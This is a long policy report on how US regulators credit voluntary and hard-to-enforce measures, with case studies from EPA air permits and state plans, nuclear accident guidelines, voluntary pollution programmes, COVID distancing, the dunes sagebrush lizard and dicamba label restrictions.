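In September 1995 the D.C. Circuit (1995) cancelled other EPA regulations that had the same federal requirement and sent them back to the agency. Anyone who reads only the published code could miss this. In July 2026 the eCFR's *Prevention of significant deterioration of air quality*, the federal permit rule for large new or modified plants in areas with clean air, still included "federally enforceable" in its definition of potential to emit.

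In 2019 EPA proposed a different condition for hazardous pollutants, that limits be "legally and practicably enforceable", but it left that definition out of the 2020 rule. "Legally" covers cases where a regulator has no legal power over a limit, and "practicably" covers cases where it has the power but cannot tell whether the plant has complied. A permit that told the coating line's owner to run it "sparingly" would have the second problem, which a cap of 3,500 hours with a logbook would avoid.

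The 2020 rule also lets a limit on one pollutant count towards another if it reduces both. Congress left that rule in place in June 2025, when it passed *Public Law 119-20* to cancel EPA's later revision.

The permit rules for changes to existing plants combine enforceable limits with forecasts. An operator first calculates whether a project would significantly increase emissions. If so, the operator calculates whether the increase would still be significant after counting other recent changes at the site. Under the eCFR text, a decrease counts in the second calculation only if it is "enforceable as a practical matter" from the start of construction. EPA (2024) proposed requiring decreases in the first calculation to be enforceable too. *Recent New Source Review Guidance Updates*, by the environmental consultancy ALL4, reports that EPA withdrew its 2024 proposals in July 2025. Under the guidance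 that ALL4 describes, EPA doesn't intend to take enforcement action unless measured emissions after the project show a significant increase, and tracking stops after five or ten years. An operator's forecast can therefore earn credit in the first calculation without an enforceable promise, but it is checked against measured emissions for a limited time.

EPA has also loosened its rules on the timing of offsets, which are emission cuts elsewhere that make up for a new plant's emissions in an area with polluted air. *EPA Issues New Guidance on Nonattainment NSR Emission Offsets* (Thomas, 2026) describes guidance of 1 July 2026 that lets an authority issue a permit before the operator has found specific offsets, if the permit contains certain enforceable conditions.

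### A capped share of a state's plan

States have to show EPA, in state implementation plans, how areas with polluted air will meet national standards. To count in a plan, an emission cut normally has to be surplus, enforceable, quantifiable and permanent. "Surplus" means the state hasn't already assumed the cut elsewhere, which prevents the double counting described earlier.

The requirement that measures be enforceable keeps many voluntary programmes from earning credit, and EPA has relaxed it in stages. Wilson (1997), in *Guidance on Incorporating Voluntary Mobile Source Emission Reduction Programs*, set out how states could claim credit for voluntary transport measures. In 2001 EPA allowed voluntary measures at stationary facilities to supply up to 3% of the reductions an area needed. EPA's *Incorporating Emerging and Voluntary Measures in a State Implementation Plan (SIP)* (2004) raised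 this limit to 6%, which also covers "emerging" measures, whose effects are hard to quantify.

EPA defines a voluntary measure here as one that nobody can enforce against an individual source. Its examples include shops that agree not to sell high-solvent products during the smog season and households that don't light their wood stoves on certain days. Participants accept no liability, and a firm can't use the same emission cut to meet other emission requirements.

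The 6% applies only to the reductions that the state still has to find. EPA describes an area that emitted 1,200 tons of pollution a day in its base year and would meet the standard at 400. Existing rules would bring it down to 700, so the state has to find another 300 tons. Voluntary and emerging measures may supply 18 of those tons.

If all those measures failed and everything else worked, the area would emit 418 tons a day, or 4.5% more than it should. A cap limits the damage from a bad estimate of participation, which partial credit alone doesn't do. But the cap is crude, because it is the same for a programme that nearly everyone joins as for one that most people ignore. EPA justified a low limit on the grounds that the measures were untested, but it didn't derive the 6% figure. A state can ask for more than 6% if it makes a "clear and convincing" case.

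Below the cap, the state still has to estimate how much each measure will achieve. EPA assumes a 20% discount for an emerging measure with significant uncertainty, but the state can raise or lower it. At 20%, a programme expected to save 20 tons a day would earn credit for 16.

### Making good the shortfall

In return for the credit, a state makes a binding commitment to carry out its part of the programme and evaluate the results. EPA suggests checking sales or inventory records for a low-solvent paint scheme, and surveying consumers about whether they changed their habits on smoggy days. The first evaluation is due within 18 months, allowing a year to run the measure and six months to study the results. Evaluations generally follow every three years after that.

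Suppose the state in EPA's example claimed 18 tons a day and a survey suggested that people had cut only 11. The state would have to find 7 more tons from enforceable measures elsewhere, or show that the area no longer needed them. It would normally have a year, or two if it had to write new rules. If the plan depended on those cuts, the state could not go past the legal deadline for meeting the air standard. A state that doesn't act in time may face federal sanctions.

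Nobody can fine a household for lighting its stove, but EPA can hold the state responsible for the missing reduction, which gives the state a reason to estimate carefully. But replacement cuts come late. With 18 months for the evaluation and up to two years for the remedy, residents could spend three and a half years breathing dirtier air than the plan called for.

A voluntary measure normally can't earn credit for replacing one that a plan or permit already requires. EPA also denies credit for voluntary measures at sources that strongly affect a local problem. This is often the case with lead or sulphur dioxide, where one plant may cause much of the pollution. A plan that relies on one smelter could fail if the owner changes their mind, whereas a few households out of thousands can drop out with little effect.

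A state may be able to avoid the cap if it has better evidence or a replacement ready. For programmes that educate the public or encourage people to save energy, EPA's separate policy on economic incentives offers the following routes:

- The state adopts backup measures in advance and commits to applying them automatically if necessary.
- It counts only reductions that have already happened.
- It has used the same approach successfully in a similar situation, and EPA's regional office gives preliminary approval.

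States can also have several measures credited in aggregate, an approach introduced in *Guidance on Incorporating Bundled Measures in a State Implementation Plan* (Page and Oge, 2005). This helps if one measure does well when another disappoints, but less if the same budget cut would weaken them all.

EPA (2016) restated the four criteria and the 6% limit, and EPA's website still listed the voluntary-measures guidance in January 2021. Because the document is guidance, EPA decides each case under the Clean Air Act when it reviews the state's plan.

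### Promises to protect a species

Under the Endangered Species Act, federal officials must consider existing conservation efforts when they decide whether to list a species as endangered or threatened. Landowners, companies and states sometimes offer a conservation plan while a decision is pending, to try to avoid the restrictions that come with a listing. In 2003 the US Fish and Wildlife Service and the National Marine Fisheries Service published a joint policy on formal plans that hadn't yet been carried out or hadn't yet shown results.

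Officials first consider how certain it is that people will do what the plan describes. The policy has nine factors for this, including secure funding, legal authority, a schedule and, where the plan depends on volunteers, a high level of certainty that enough of them will join. They then consider whether the effort will work, using six more factors, such as measurable objectives and a plan for monitoring. These two judgements correspond to the adoption rate and effectiveness in the formula from the first section, but officials don't have to put a number on either.

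Officials can let the plan affect their decision only if they are certain enough of both to treat a threat as already reduced. In practice, the people who offer the plan need to supply much of the evidence. If they later fall behind, the agencies reconsider the species' status and may begin the listing process, as could have happened with the dunes sagebrush lizard, discussed later. Because a listing would also restrict landowners who had kept their promises, participants have a reason to watch one another, though this risk may discourage a landowner who expects the neighbours to drop out.

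### Voluntary standards for consumer products

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) must by law rely on a voluntary industry standard instead of writing its own rule if following the standard would eliminate or adequately reduce the risk and "substantial compliance" is likely. Before the CPSC can impose a rule on an industry that has adopted such a standard, it has to find that one of these conditions isn't met. Missing evidence therefore tends to favour the voluntary standard, whereas under the potential-to-emit test it counts against the plant.

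The statute doesn't define "substantial" as a percentage. The members of Congress who negotiated this provision in 1981 indicated that the Commission should generally count complying products rather than complying manufacturers. If nine of ten firms follow a standard but the tenth makes 70% of the products, only 30% of products comply.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) measured compliance before it regulated adult portable bed rails in 2023. These rails attach to a bed, and people have died after becoming trapped between the rail and the mattress. A voluntary standard had existed since 2017, but CPSC staff bought and tested rails in two rounds and found no model that met all of it. The Commission concluded that substantial compliance was unlikely and made the standard mandatory, with changes. The case was unusually easy because the results were so poor that the Commission did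 not have to decide how much compliance counts as "substantial."

A measure can seem adequate when the two conditions are judged separately and still remove too little risk overall. Suppose a standard removes 75% of the risk from each product that follows it, and 75% of products do. Someone might reasonably call both figures adequate, but the standard removes only 56% of the total risk.

### Layers of protection in chemical plants

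Chemical engineers use layer of protection analysis to estimate how often an accident would get past all of a plant's defences. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry-supported body of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, set out the method in a 2001 book. The analyst estimates how often something goes wrong and multiplies that frequency by the chance that each defence fails.

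Suppose a fault starts to overfill a tank once every ten years. An operator who hears an alarm fails to stop the flow one time in ten, and an automatic shut-off valve fails one time in a hundred. The tank would then overflow about once in 10,000 years. If the company's limit is once in 100,000 years, the plant needs another defence.

A defence earns this credit only if it can stop the accident by itself and is independent of both the original fault and the other defences. Someone must also be able to audit it, using tests, inspections or records to check that it still works. If the tank overfills because its level gauge has stuck, and the alarm uses the same gauge, the alarm will not sound. The analyst then gives the alarm no credit, and the estimate becomes one overflow in 1,000 years.

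In this kind of analysis, human action normally earns credit for at most a tenfold reduction in risk, and only if there is a clear warning, enough time to respond, and an operator trained to follow a simple written procedure. Training, procedures and warning signs don't usually earn separate credit, because the operator's failure rate of one time in ten already reflects them.

Whether a law requires the defence does not affect the calculation. An alarm response that the company introduced voluntarily can earn a factor of ten if the company tests it, while a legally required procedure that nobody checks may earn nothing. The weak point is that the company's own team usually decides whether a defence qualifies.

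### Enforceability, adoption and performance

| Test | What earns credit | Who has to make the case | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential to emit | An effective limit that a government can enforce | The plant's owner | EPA calculates emissions without the limit, and stricter rules may apply |
| Voluntary cuts in state air plans | A credible estimate within the 6% cap, backed by the state's commitment | The state | No credit at the start, or replacement cuts if results fall short |
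| Conservation plans | Enough certainty that people will carry out the plan and that it will work | Federal officials, using evidence from the plan's sponsors | The plan doesn't count towards avoiding a listing, and later failure prompts a new review |
| Voluntary product standards | Adequate risk reduction and likely substantial compliance | The Commission, if it wants to regulate instead | The Commission may write a mandatory rule |
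| Layers of protection | An effective, independent and auditable defence | The company's analysts | No credit, and the plant may need another defence |

Potential to emit is mainly a test of enforceability. The conservation policy mainly tests whether people will adopt a measure and whether it will work. The product-safety test is much the same for a standard, although test results can settle whether products comply. Layer of protection analysis depends on performance, which the company has to keep checking. State air plans combine all three approaches, because the state forecasts participation, accepts an enforceable duty and measures the result.

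The tests can lead to very different conclusions about the workshop's half-face respirators. Workers wear them 80% of the time out of habit, which cuts the dust they breathe by a factor of 3.6. An assessor who required an enforceable limit would give the masks no credit. A product-safety regulator would have to decide whether 80% is substantial compliance and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A chemical engineer would probably not count the masks as a protective layer, even with perfect records of their use, because a layer normally has to cut the risk at least tenfold.

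## How reliably are voluntary practices adopted and kept up?

Every test in the previous section depends on judging whether people will adopt a measure and keep it up, and the record on this is mixed. All US nuclear plants adopted a set of voluntary accident guidelines, but many did not regularly review them or practise using them. Voluntary pollution programmes have often achieved less than their raw figures suggested. When COVID-19 reached the United States, however, most of the fall in visits to shops and other businesses came from people's own choices, and legal orders explained little of it.

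### Accident guidelines at 104 reactors

A nuclear plant's technical staff use severe accident management guidelines to limit the harm once the reactor core is damaged and the ordinary emergency procedures no longer help. The industry wrote the guidelines after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) encouraged but did not require plants to adopt them. Every plant had them by the end of 1998, according to the NRC's *Closure of Tier 3 Additional Recommendation*.

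After the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, the NRC told its inspectors to examine the guidelines at all 104 operating US reactors. The NRC published the results that June:

| What inspectors found | Share of plants |
|---|---|
| The plant had the guidelines | 100% |
| It kept a copy in its technical support centre | 97% |
| It had given staff initial training | 92% |
| It kept a copy in the control room | 89% |
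| It kept a copy in its emergency operations facility | 71% |
| It included the guidelines in periodic drills | 61% |
| It included them in periodic review and revision | 42% |

Nearly every plant had written the guidelines and given staff their initial training, which are one-off jobs, but far fewer kept up the drills and reviews, which have to be repeated for as long as the plant runs. Lochbaum (2016), a critic of the NRC who had taught reactor technology there, gives slightly different figures for drills (60%) and reviews (47%) in *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants*. Lochbaum also reports that 77% of plants retrained staff periodically and 75% updated the guidelines when they modified the plant.

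An assessor could put the adoption rate at 100% or at 42%, depending on what counts as adoption. Guidelines are more likely to work if a plant both reviews and practises them, but the NRC's totals don't show how many plants did both. The share could be anywhere from 3% to 42%. (If 61% did one and 42% did the other, at least 3% must have done both.)

Some plants had not fully adopted the guidelines or kept them up. Jeff Baran, one of the NRC's four commissioners in 2015, described several in the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2015). One site had not revised its conditions for starting to use the guidelines since 1998, although licence changes had directly affected them. At another, 8 of the 33 members of the emergency organisation were not qualified on the guidelines, and two of the four site emergency directors had no training in them. A third site had never fully adopted the original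 1990s version and had held no drill since 1998.

Lochbaum writes that guidelines at the Watts Bar nuclear plant in Tennessee told operators to turn on devices that remove explosive hydrogen, but the owner had stopped testing and maintaining those devices and planned to take them out. Watts Bar would still count towards the 100% of plants that had guidelines.

### The required programme at the same plants

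The NRC also had a rough comparison group, because after the attacks of 11 September 2001 it required every plant to have guidelines for losing large areas of the site to fire or explosion. The NRC's *Enhancing Reactor Safety in the 21st Century* (2011), a task force's review of the lessons of Fukushima, compared this required programme with the voluntary one.

Plants had introduced both programmes effectively, including the initial training, and some had maintained both well. Others had treated the voluntary guidelines much less rigorously. The task force said that inspectors would have found multiple violations if the voluntary programme had been required. Because the same companies ran both programmes, differences in general management quality between plants can't easily explain the result.

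The comparison is still imperfect, because the voluntary guidelines were older and had more time to decay, and because the NRC inspected the two programmes differently. It checked the required guidelines in routine inspections every three years. According to Baran, NRC staff decided in 2000 that regular inspection of the voluntary guidelines was inappropriate because they had "no regulatory basis". Plants then maintained them for over a decade without NRC inspections. The comparison therefore can't show whether the requirement itself or the inspections that came with it kept standards up.

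NRC's *Summary of Observations* describes the implementation of the voluntary guidelines as inconsistent but says that none of the observations, taken individually, was a significant safety issue. The inspections did not show that the guidelines would have failed in an accident, and the task force said explicitly that it did not draw that conclusion. The inspectors measured part of the adoption rate in the first section's formula, but not how much the lapses reduced the guidelines' effectiveness. An assessor would need to know both before giving partial credit.

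### The proposal to make the guidelines mandatory

The task force recommended that the NRC order plants to combine the voluntary guidelines with their other emergency procedures, and that it write a rule requiring realistic training and exercises. In 2013, NRC's *Detailed Discussion of Recommended Improvement Activities* identified a wider need for a process to ensure "consistent long-term maintenance of voluntary industry initiatives". The staff thought the public would remain adequately protected without one, but expected their proposed changes to improve safety modestly.

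In April 2015 the staff asked the commissioners to propose a rule that included the accident guidelines. Three of the four commissioners voted to take the guidelines out. They gave several reasons:

- Stephen Burns, the chairman, said that plants had corrected the lapses found in 2011 and that the industry had since updated its guidance. He did not think it valid to assume that the guidelines were still in their 2011 condition.
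- Kristine Svinicki said that the available risk figures showed only a small safety benefit, and that the staff had relied too much on benefits they could not quantify.
- William Ostendorff said that the guidelines were not needed for adequate protection, so the NRC's policy allowed the industry to continue them voluntarily. He also noted that every site was to make a written commitment to maintain them.

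Baran disputed the evidence for a small benefit. The staff had borrowed their figures from an analysis for a different rule. That analysis covered only two types of reactor containment and left out some of the ways a core could be damaged. The NRC's independent safety advisers agreed that the figures couldn't support broad conclusions about all US plants. However, these flaws don't show that the benefit was large, and the staff had to make up the difference with qualitative arguments.

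Baran also pointed out that, according to the industry's trade group, the rule would require only what plants were already doing. He concluded that it would bring a substantial benefit at little or no cost. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the work plants would do anyway reduces the rule's benefit as well as its cost. The rule would serve to keep plants from abandoning these practices, so its value depended on how likely the commissioners thought that was.

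The history gave some reason for concern. Plants had already made written commitments in 1995, under industry guidance that called for them to include severe accidents in their training programmes and have a way of considering new information. Inspectors still found lapses, and issued formal findings to four sites for problems in carrying out their commitments. The NRC's crediting procedure counts a written commitment in favour of a voluntary measure, but these commitments did not stop some plants from neglecting the work when nobody was checking.

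Inspection was the main difference the second time. All four commissioners either approved of some oversight or did not object to it in writing, and Burns, Ostendorff and Baran each asked the staff to check the guidelines periodically. The Union of Concerned Scientists objected in *NRC Rejects Recommendation to Require Nuclear Plant Owners to Establish Plans* (2015) that the NRC still could not cite a plant for deficient guidelines. Ostendorff answered that a plant that broke its commitment could receive a notice of deviation, but he acknowledged that the initiative was not directly enforceable.

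The oversight that followed was fairly light. Plants committed to updating their guidelines within three years or two refuelling outages of a new industry version, whichever was longer. Under the NRC inspection procedure *Plant Modifications* (2019), inspectors would check these updates once at each site, in 2022 or earlier if the site was ready. The check addresses periodic review, which had the weakest figure in 2011 (42%), but it does not cover drills. Lochbaum had warned that inspectors would have no performance to judge if plants were not required to train staff or run exercises.

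The NRC did make other lessons of Fukushima compulsory. Its 2019 final rule, *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events*, extended earlier orders on emergency strategies and on instruments for monitoring spent fuel. The 2019 version of the inspection procedure for plant modifications may no longer describe current practice, because the NRC moved selected guidance from it into another procedure in May 2026.

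### Why raw figures flatter voluntary programmes

The nuclear inspections measured whether plants kept up a practice. Evaluations of voluntary pollution programmes estimate how much lower emissions were than they would have been without the programme, which is harder to measure.

A fall in participants' emissions after they join a voluntary programme doesn't show that the programme caused it. Suppose half the factories in an industry have already ordered cleaner equipment that will cut their emissions by 40%, and the other half will cut theirs by 10%. The government then announces a voluntary programme. The first group joins because they wouldn't have to change their plans, and the second group stays out and doesn't change its plans either. Participants' emissions fall by 40%, but they would have fallen by the same amount without the programme.

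Comparing participants with non-participants doesn't solve the problem, because firms choose whether to join. In this invented example, participants did better by 30 percentage points entirely because of this self-selection. Self-selection can also hide a real benefit, for example if firms with worsening pollution join to repair their reputations. Researchers try to correct for it by comparing firms with similar histories, or by finding something that affects whether a firm joins but doesn't otherwise affect its emissions.

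Not all of the reductions reported under EPA's 33/50 programme can be credited to it. In 1991 the agency invited companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals, with targets of a 33% total reduction by 1992 and 50% by 1995. About 1,300 companies took part, and releases reached the 50% target a year early. But EPA measured the reductions from 1988, so the total included three years of cuts made before the programme existed. It also included cuts by companies that never joined.

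*EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (Khanna and Damon, 1999) estimated that the programme cut chemical firms' releases by about 28% between 1991 and 1993, after allowing for self-selection. Later studies were less favourable. *Did the EPA's Voluntary Industrial Toxics Program Reduce Emissions?* (Gamper-Rabindran, 2006) excluded two ozone-depleting chemicals that firms had to phase out anyway, and the programme's apparent benefit disappeared in several key industries, including chemicals. *Can Voluntary Pollution Prevention Programs Fulfill Their Promises?* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2007) concluded that participants' emissions were already falling and that joining had not caused the decline.

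An assessor who credited the programme with the whole 50% would clearly be wrong. Even with years of data, estimates of its effect range from a substantial reduction to almost none, depending on which chemicals researchers include and what trend they assume. A forecast of what a new programme will achieve should be at least as uncertain.

### Responsible Care

The US chemical industry's main trade association launched its Responsible Care programme in 1988, four years after a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to commit to codes of practice on pollution, safety and other subjects. During the years these studies cover, the association neither required outside verification nor expelled members for breaking the codes.

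King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, with other chemical firms between 1987 and 1996. Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox took this as evidence that firms could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work, and that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

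In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They corrected for firms' decisions to join a self-regulation programme by using characteristics of the firm rather than the plant. On average, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants owned by non-members. Pollution across all the plants fell by about 4% a year over this period, so members' emissions could fall even while the programme kept them higher than they would otherwise have been.

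The corrected estimate of 15.9% could be wrong if the characteristics used to predict membership also affected pollution in some other way. But neither study gives an assessor grounds to lower a plant's estimated pollution because its owner had joined. Owners who joined committed to applying the codes, but joining was a poor measure of whether their plants applied them. The association has since required outside certification, so these results may not describe its current members.

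Most programmes probably fall between this result and the early estimate for 33/50. Morgenstern and Pizer (2007), in *Reality Check*, collected evaluations of seven voluntary programmes in the United States, Europe and Japan. The typical improvement was around 5% compared with what would have happened otherwise. In such a case, a risk assessment that ignored the programme would slightly overstate the risk, but one that assumed the programme met its official target could badly understate it.

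### Voluntary distancing in the pandemic

The strongest evidence for counting voluntary behaviour comes from the first months of COVID-19. In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2021) used mobile-phone data on visits to 2.25 million businesses in 110 industries to test whether stay-at-home orders had emptied American shops and restaurants.

"Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion" (Goolsbee and Syverson) compared customer visits to businesses in the same local area but on opposite sides of a state or county border, where COVID shutdown orders differed. Customers on both sides would have had similar local news and fears, so a difference in visits would mainly reflect the orders. Total visits fell by 60 percentage points, but the orders explained only 7 of those points. Visits had started falling before the orders took effect and fell more in counties with more COVID deaths. Customers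 also moved from crowded shops to quieter ones in the same industry, as people would if they were trying to avoid infection.

Without any orders, activity would still have fallen by around 53 percentage points, but a forecast that gave voluntary distancing no credit would have shown no fall. Attributing the whole decline to the orders would have overstated their effect more than eightfold. Visits recovered only modestly when states lifted their orders, which supports the low estimate of the orders' effect.

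The border comparison would miss part of an order's effect if the order also frightened people in the next county. Visits to businesses, which the study measured, are also only a rough guide to the risk of infection. Even so, these problems would have to be very large for the orders to account for most of the decline.

Distancing had to last only months to produce this result, while a nuclear plant's operator has to maintain its accident guidelines for decades. People's behaviour also followed the number of deaths around them, so an assessor couldn't assume it would stay the same once the danger seemed to have passed. Petherick and colleagues (2021), in *A Worldwide Assessment of Changes in Adherence to COVID-19 Protective Behaviours*, found signs of such changes in surveys from 14 countries between March and December 2020. Reported physical distancing weakened somewhat over time, though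 mask-wearing increased.

### What makes a voluntary practice last?

People are more likely to keep up a practice that protects them. Somebody who avoided a crowded shop in April 2020 lowered their own chance of falling ill, whereas a chemical plant that cuts its toxic emissions mostly benefits its neighbours. Responsible Care, a voluntary chemical industry programme, allows an unusually direct test because its codes covered both pollution and accidents, and an explosion damages the owner's plant as well as the surrounding area. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, estimated that membership reduced accidents by about 69%. However, the programme apparently raised toxic pollution over the same years. An assessor might reasonably give substantial credit for a member's accident precautions but none for its promises to cut pollution.

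How much a practice demands over time also matters, which fits the NRC's reasons for asking about continuing costs. Wearing a mask takes less effort than staying away from friends, and people kept it up better in 2020, although laws requiring masks probably helped. In the nuclear industry, one-off steps were more common than recurring ones, even within the same set of guidelines. Voluntary adoption of equipment also succeeded in one case. In 1989 the NRC asked the owners of reactors with Mark I containments, a small type of containment building, to install strengthened vents for releasing pressure in an accident, and all of them eventually did so without a rule.

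The vents were a partial success, however. Every Mark I plant had one by 2011, but the designs varied, and some relied on valves that needed the AC power a plant would lose in a long blackout. The task force wanted the NRC to order reliable vents. Adoption was also lower where the NRC had pressed less hard. For reactors with the slightly larger Mark II containment, the NRC left the decision to plant-by-plant assessments, and only three of eight had installed the vents by 2011.

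A practice is easier to neglect if nobody outside the organisation can see it. Plants could neglect the accident guidelines unnoticed because they almost never needed them and the NRC had stopped checking. Shoppers could see daily reports of the danger and could tell whether a shop was crowded. Regular inspection can make a hidden practice visible without making it compulsory, and the commissioners chose this compromise in 2015. Its value depends on what the inspectors examine. Checking that a plant has a current document would not reveal that half its emergency team had never practised using it.

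Other firms can also punish neglect if they have the information and the will. Lenox and Nash (2003), in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection*, compared four trade-association programmes. Responsible Care attracted dirtier firms, but a forestry programme that expelled members for failing to comply attracted cleaner ones. A credible threat of expulsion may therefore keep members compliant and discourage firms that never intended to change from joining. It gives an assessor more reason to treat membership as evidence of good practice, provided the association does expel members.

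Researchers disagree about whether the threat of government regulation helps voluntary programmes. Many argue that firms make more effort in a programme when they expect the government to regulate if it fails. Inaraja Vera (2025) accepts that this can happen but argues that the threat can also reduce enrolment, and that voluntary programmes are often most useful where regulation isn't feasible. For an assessor, whether the threat will last matters more than whether it helps or hinders.

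## What happens when an assumed measure is not applied?

When an assessor counts on a measure that people don't apply, it is hard to tell how much of the harm that follows comes from that mistake, because other things usually go wrong too. This problem arises in the cases of a lizard in the oilfields of Texas and New Mexico, a weedkiller that drifts onto neighbouring farms, and salt in English food. In the case of an animal-disease laboratory in Kansas, reviewers challenged the assumptions before anyone could apply or neglect the measures.

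### The dunes sagebrush lizard

The dunes sagebrush lizard lives only among the shinnery oak dunes of south-eastern New Mexico and western Texas. The dunes lie above the Permian Basin, where companies flatten them to make room for oil wells and roads. In December 2010 the US Fish and Wildlife Service proposed listing the lizard as endangered, which would have made it illegal to harm the animals. Landowners and companies in New Mexico had already joined voluntary agreements to protect its habitat, but Texas had no similar agreements.

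The Texas Comptroller, the state's chief financial officer, then developed a separate plan for Texas with oil companies, landowners and farming interests. Companies that enrolled agreed to avoid lizard habitat where they could and to make up for the damage where they couldn't. In return, the Service promised not to place further restrictions on their enrolled land if it later listed the lizard.

In June 2012 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service dropped its proposal to list the dunes sagebrush lizard. *Withdrawal of the Proposed Rule To List Dunes Sagebrush Lizard* (2012) reported that voluntary agreements covered 83% of the lizard's habitat in New Mexico and 71% of its mapped habitat in Texas. The Service expected the agreements in Texas to succeed as those in New Mexico had. New Mexico's had run for more than three years without a reported breach, and two major oil operators had joined the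 agreements in both states.

But the Service was using the New Mexico scheme's record to predict the success of the Texas scheme, which was harder to check and whose permit was only four months old. In New Mexico, the organisation running the agreements looked up newly approved wells every week and compared their locations with the enrolled land. Texas kept its participants' details confidential, so the Service would receive figures for whole groups of dunes without knowing which properties had joined.

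Environmentalists immediately objected that the plan had no means of enforcement, according to the Texas news outlet GoSanAngelo (2012). This was slightly overstated, because the plan's administrator could withdraw a company's benefits and the Service could suspend the whole permit. Defenders of Wildlife, a conservation group, pointed out that voluntary efforts on private or state land had rarely led the Service to decline to list a species.

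Defenders of Wildlife and another group sued and lost. In *Defenders of Wildlife and Center for Biological Diversity v. Sally Jewell* (2016), the D.C. Circuit accepted that the Texas plan had been critical to the Service's decision. But it considered only whether the Service had acted reasonably on the evidence it had in 2012, and did not assess how well the plan was working by 2016. It also did not decide whether the law allowed the Service to rely on voluntary plans at all, because the groups had given up that argument in the lower court.

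The groups also argued that companies would have less reason to enrol once the Service had decided against a listing. The Service replied that the threat of a later listing remained. The judges found this reasonable, although they acknowledged that the plan, like some regulatory regimes, "may not be foolproof".

Enrolment did fall. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Endangered Species Status for the Dunes Sagebrush Lizard* (2024) describes a plan that had not performed as expected:

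| | What the Service expected of the Texas plan in 2012 | What it reported in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | 71% of mapped habitat, and rising | A significant decline over several years |
| Habitat loss | No more than 1% in three years and 10% in 30 | Harm to 1,847 hectares between 2012 and 2018 |
| Making up for damage | Restoring or protecting as much habitat as companies destroyed | Little benefit from some measures, such as clearing mesquite shrubs |
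| Monitoring | Monthly and annual reports that would show whether companies were complying | Uncertainty about how far companies had applied the measures, and where |

In 2018 the Comptroller proposed a replacement plan and then stopped running the existing one. The Service rejected the replacement and transferred the permit to a new administrator in 2020. It listed the lizard as endangered in May 2024. Sonner (2024) reported for the Associated Press that the Service by then considered the lizard "functionally extinct" across 47% of its range.

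The failure of the Texas plan explains only part of this decline. The 1,847 hectares are about 2.3% of the Texas habitat that the Service mapped in 2012. At that rate, losses would have reached the plan's 30-year limit after about 26 years, only about four years early. The Service had accepted a good deal of damage when it approved the plan.

Much of the harm came from people outside the plan or from before it existed. The first mine for fracking sand opened in the area in 2017, and 17 sites had registered by the end of 2018. These mines remove the dunes and oaks completely. A century of drilling had also left a network of roads and well pads, which still break up the habitat after the wells close. Maps made after 2012 showed the Service this older damage more clearly, which is partly why the lizard's prospects looked worse in 2024.

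High enrolment did not stop the habitat from becoming more fragmented in New Mexico either. Participants there eventually covered about 85% of the lizard's range in the state, but they could still build 30 metres from the dunes. An assessor who predicted enrolment correctly would still have overestimated the protection if they assumed that the measures worked.

Listing the lizard in 2012 would have restricted sand miners and oil companies that never joined a plan, so the species probably lost some habitat because it was not listed. Listing would not have removed the old well pads. The 2024 figures don't separate these effects. The dispute over how much credit the voluntary plans deserve has continued. Texas sued to overturn the listing, arguing in *Texas's Complaint and Petition for Review* (2024) that the Service had ignored voluntary efforts. The Service maintained that it had considered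 them, but that after several years it could judge them by their results.

### Dicamba and the instructions on the label

Dicamba is a weedkiller that also damages many crops. Seed companies developed soybeans and cotton that survive it, so farmers could spray it over growing plants. But dicamba evaporates easily, and the spray or vapour can drift onto a neighbour's land.

According to the Network for Public Health Law's *National Family Farm Coalition v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*, EPA approved new dicamba products for these crops for two years in 2016, with label restrictions meant to reduce drift. In 2018 it approved them for another two years, with stricter instructions. Both times, EPA assumed that farmers would follow the label and that this would limit the damage.

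These instructions were mandatory because US law forbids using a pesticide in a way that conflicts with its label. State governments do most of the enforcement. EPA gave credit for the instructions, but the legal duty to follow them did not ensure compliance.

Centner recounts in a law review article that farmers began using the new dicamba products in 2017, and that spray and vapour injured plants on neighbouring land, including soybeans that could not tolerate dicamba. In June 2020 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled the approvals in *National Family Farm Coalition v. Usepa*. The judges found that the 2016 and 2017 labels had been "difficult if not impossible to follow", even for conscientious users. The 2018 label was even more demanding, and EPA did not acknowledge in its decision the evidence it had that farmers were unlikely to follow it.

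Stricter label instructions can reduce protection if fewer people follow them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one set of instructions prevents 60% of drift damage when farmers follow it, and 80% of them do. It prevents 48% of the damage overall. A stricter set prevents 90% when farmers follow it, but only 40% of them manage to, so it prevents 36% overall. An assessor who assumed full compliance in both cases would report an improvement from 60% to 90%.

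The judges also found that EPA had understated the damage. People had reported far fewer cases than had occurred, and EPA described the harm as "potential" and "alleged" when it was substantial and undisputed. Understating the damage made the assumption about labels harder to correct, since reports of damaged crops were one of the main signs that the instructions weren't working.

The ruling doesn't settle how much of the damage came from people breaking the instructions. Dicamba can evaporate after a farmer has applied it correctly, so it would probably have damaged some crops even if everyone had complied. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to compare damage near fields where farmers followed the label with damage near fields where they didn't. The ruling does establish that EPA gave the instructions full credit when its own records supported a lower figure. In the methylene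 chloride case six years later, the Fifth Circuit faulted EPA for the opposite mistake, ignoring evidence that workers did protect themselves.

EPA approved dicamba for these crops again on 27 October 2020, less than five months after the Ninth Circuit's ruling. Opponents sued, and in *CBD v. EPA dicamba Amended Complaint* (2021) they accused the agency of trying to "paper over" the problems the judges had found. Centner also concludes that EPA again failed to account properly for the costs. In February 2024 a federal court in Arizona cancelled the 2020 approvals too. EPA has since moved to approve the spray again.

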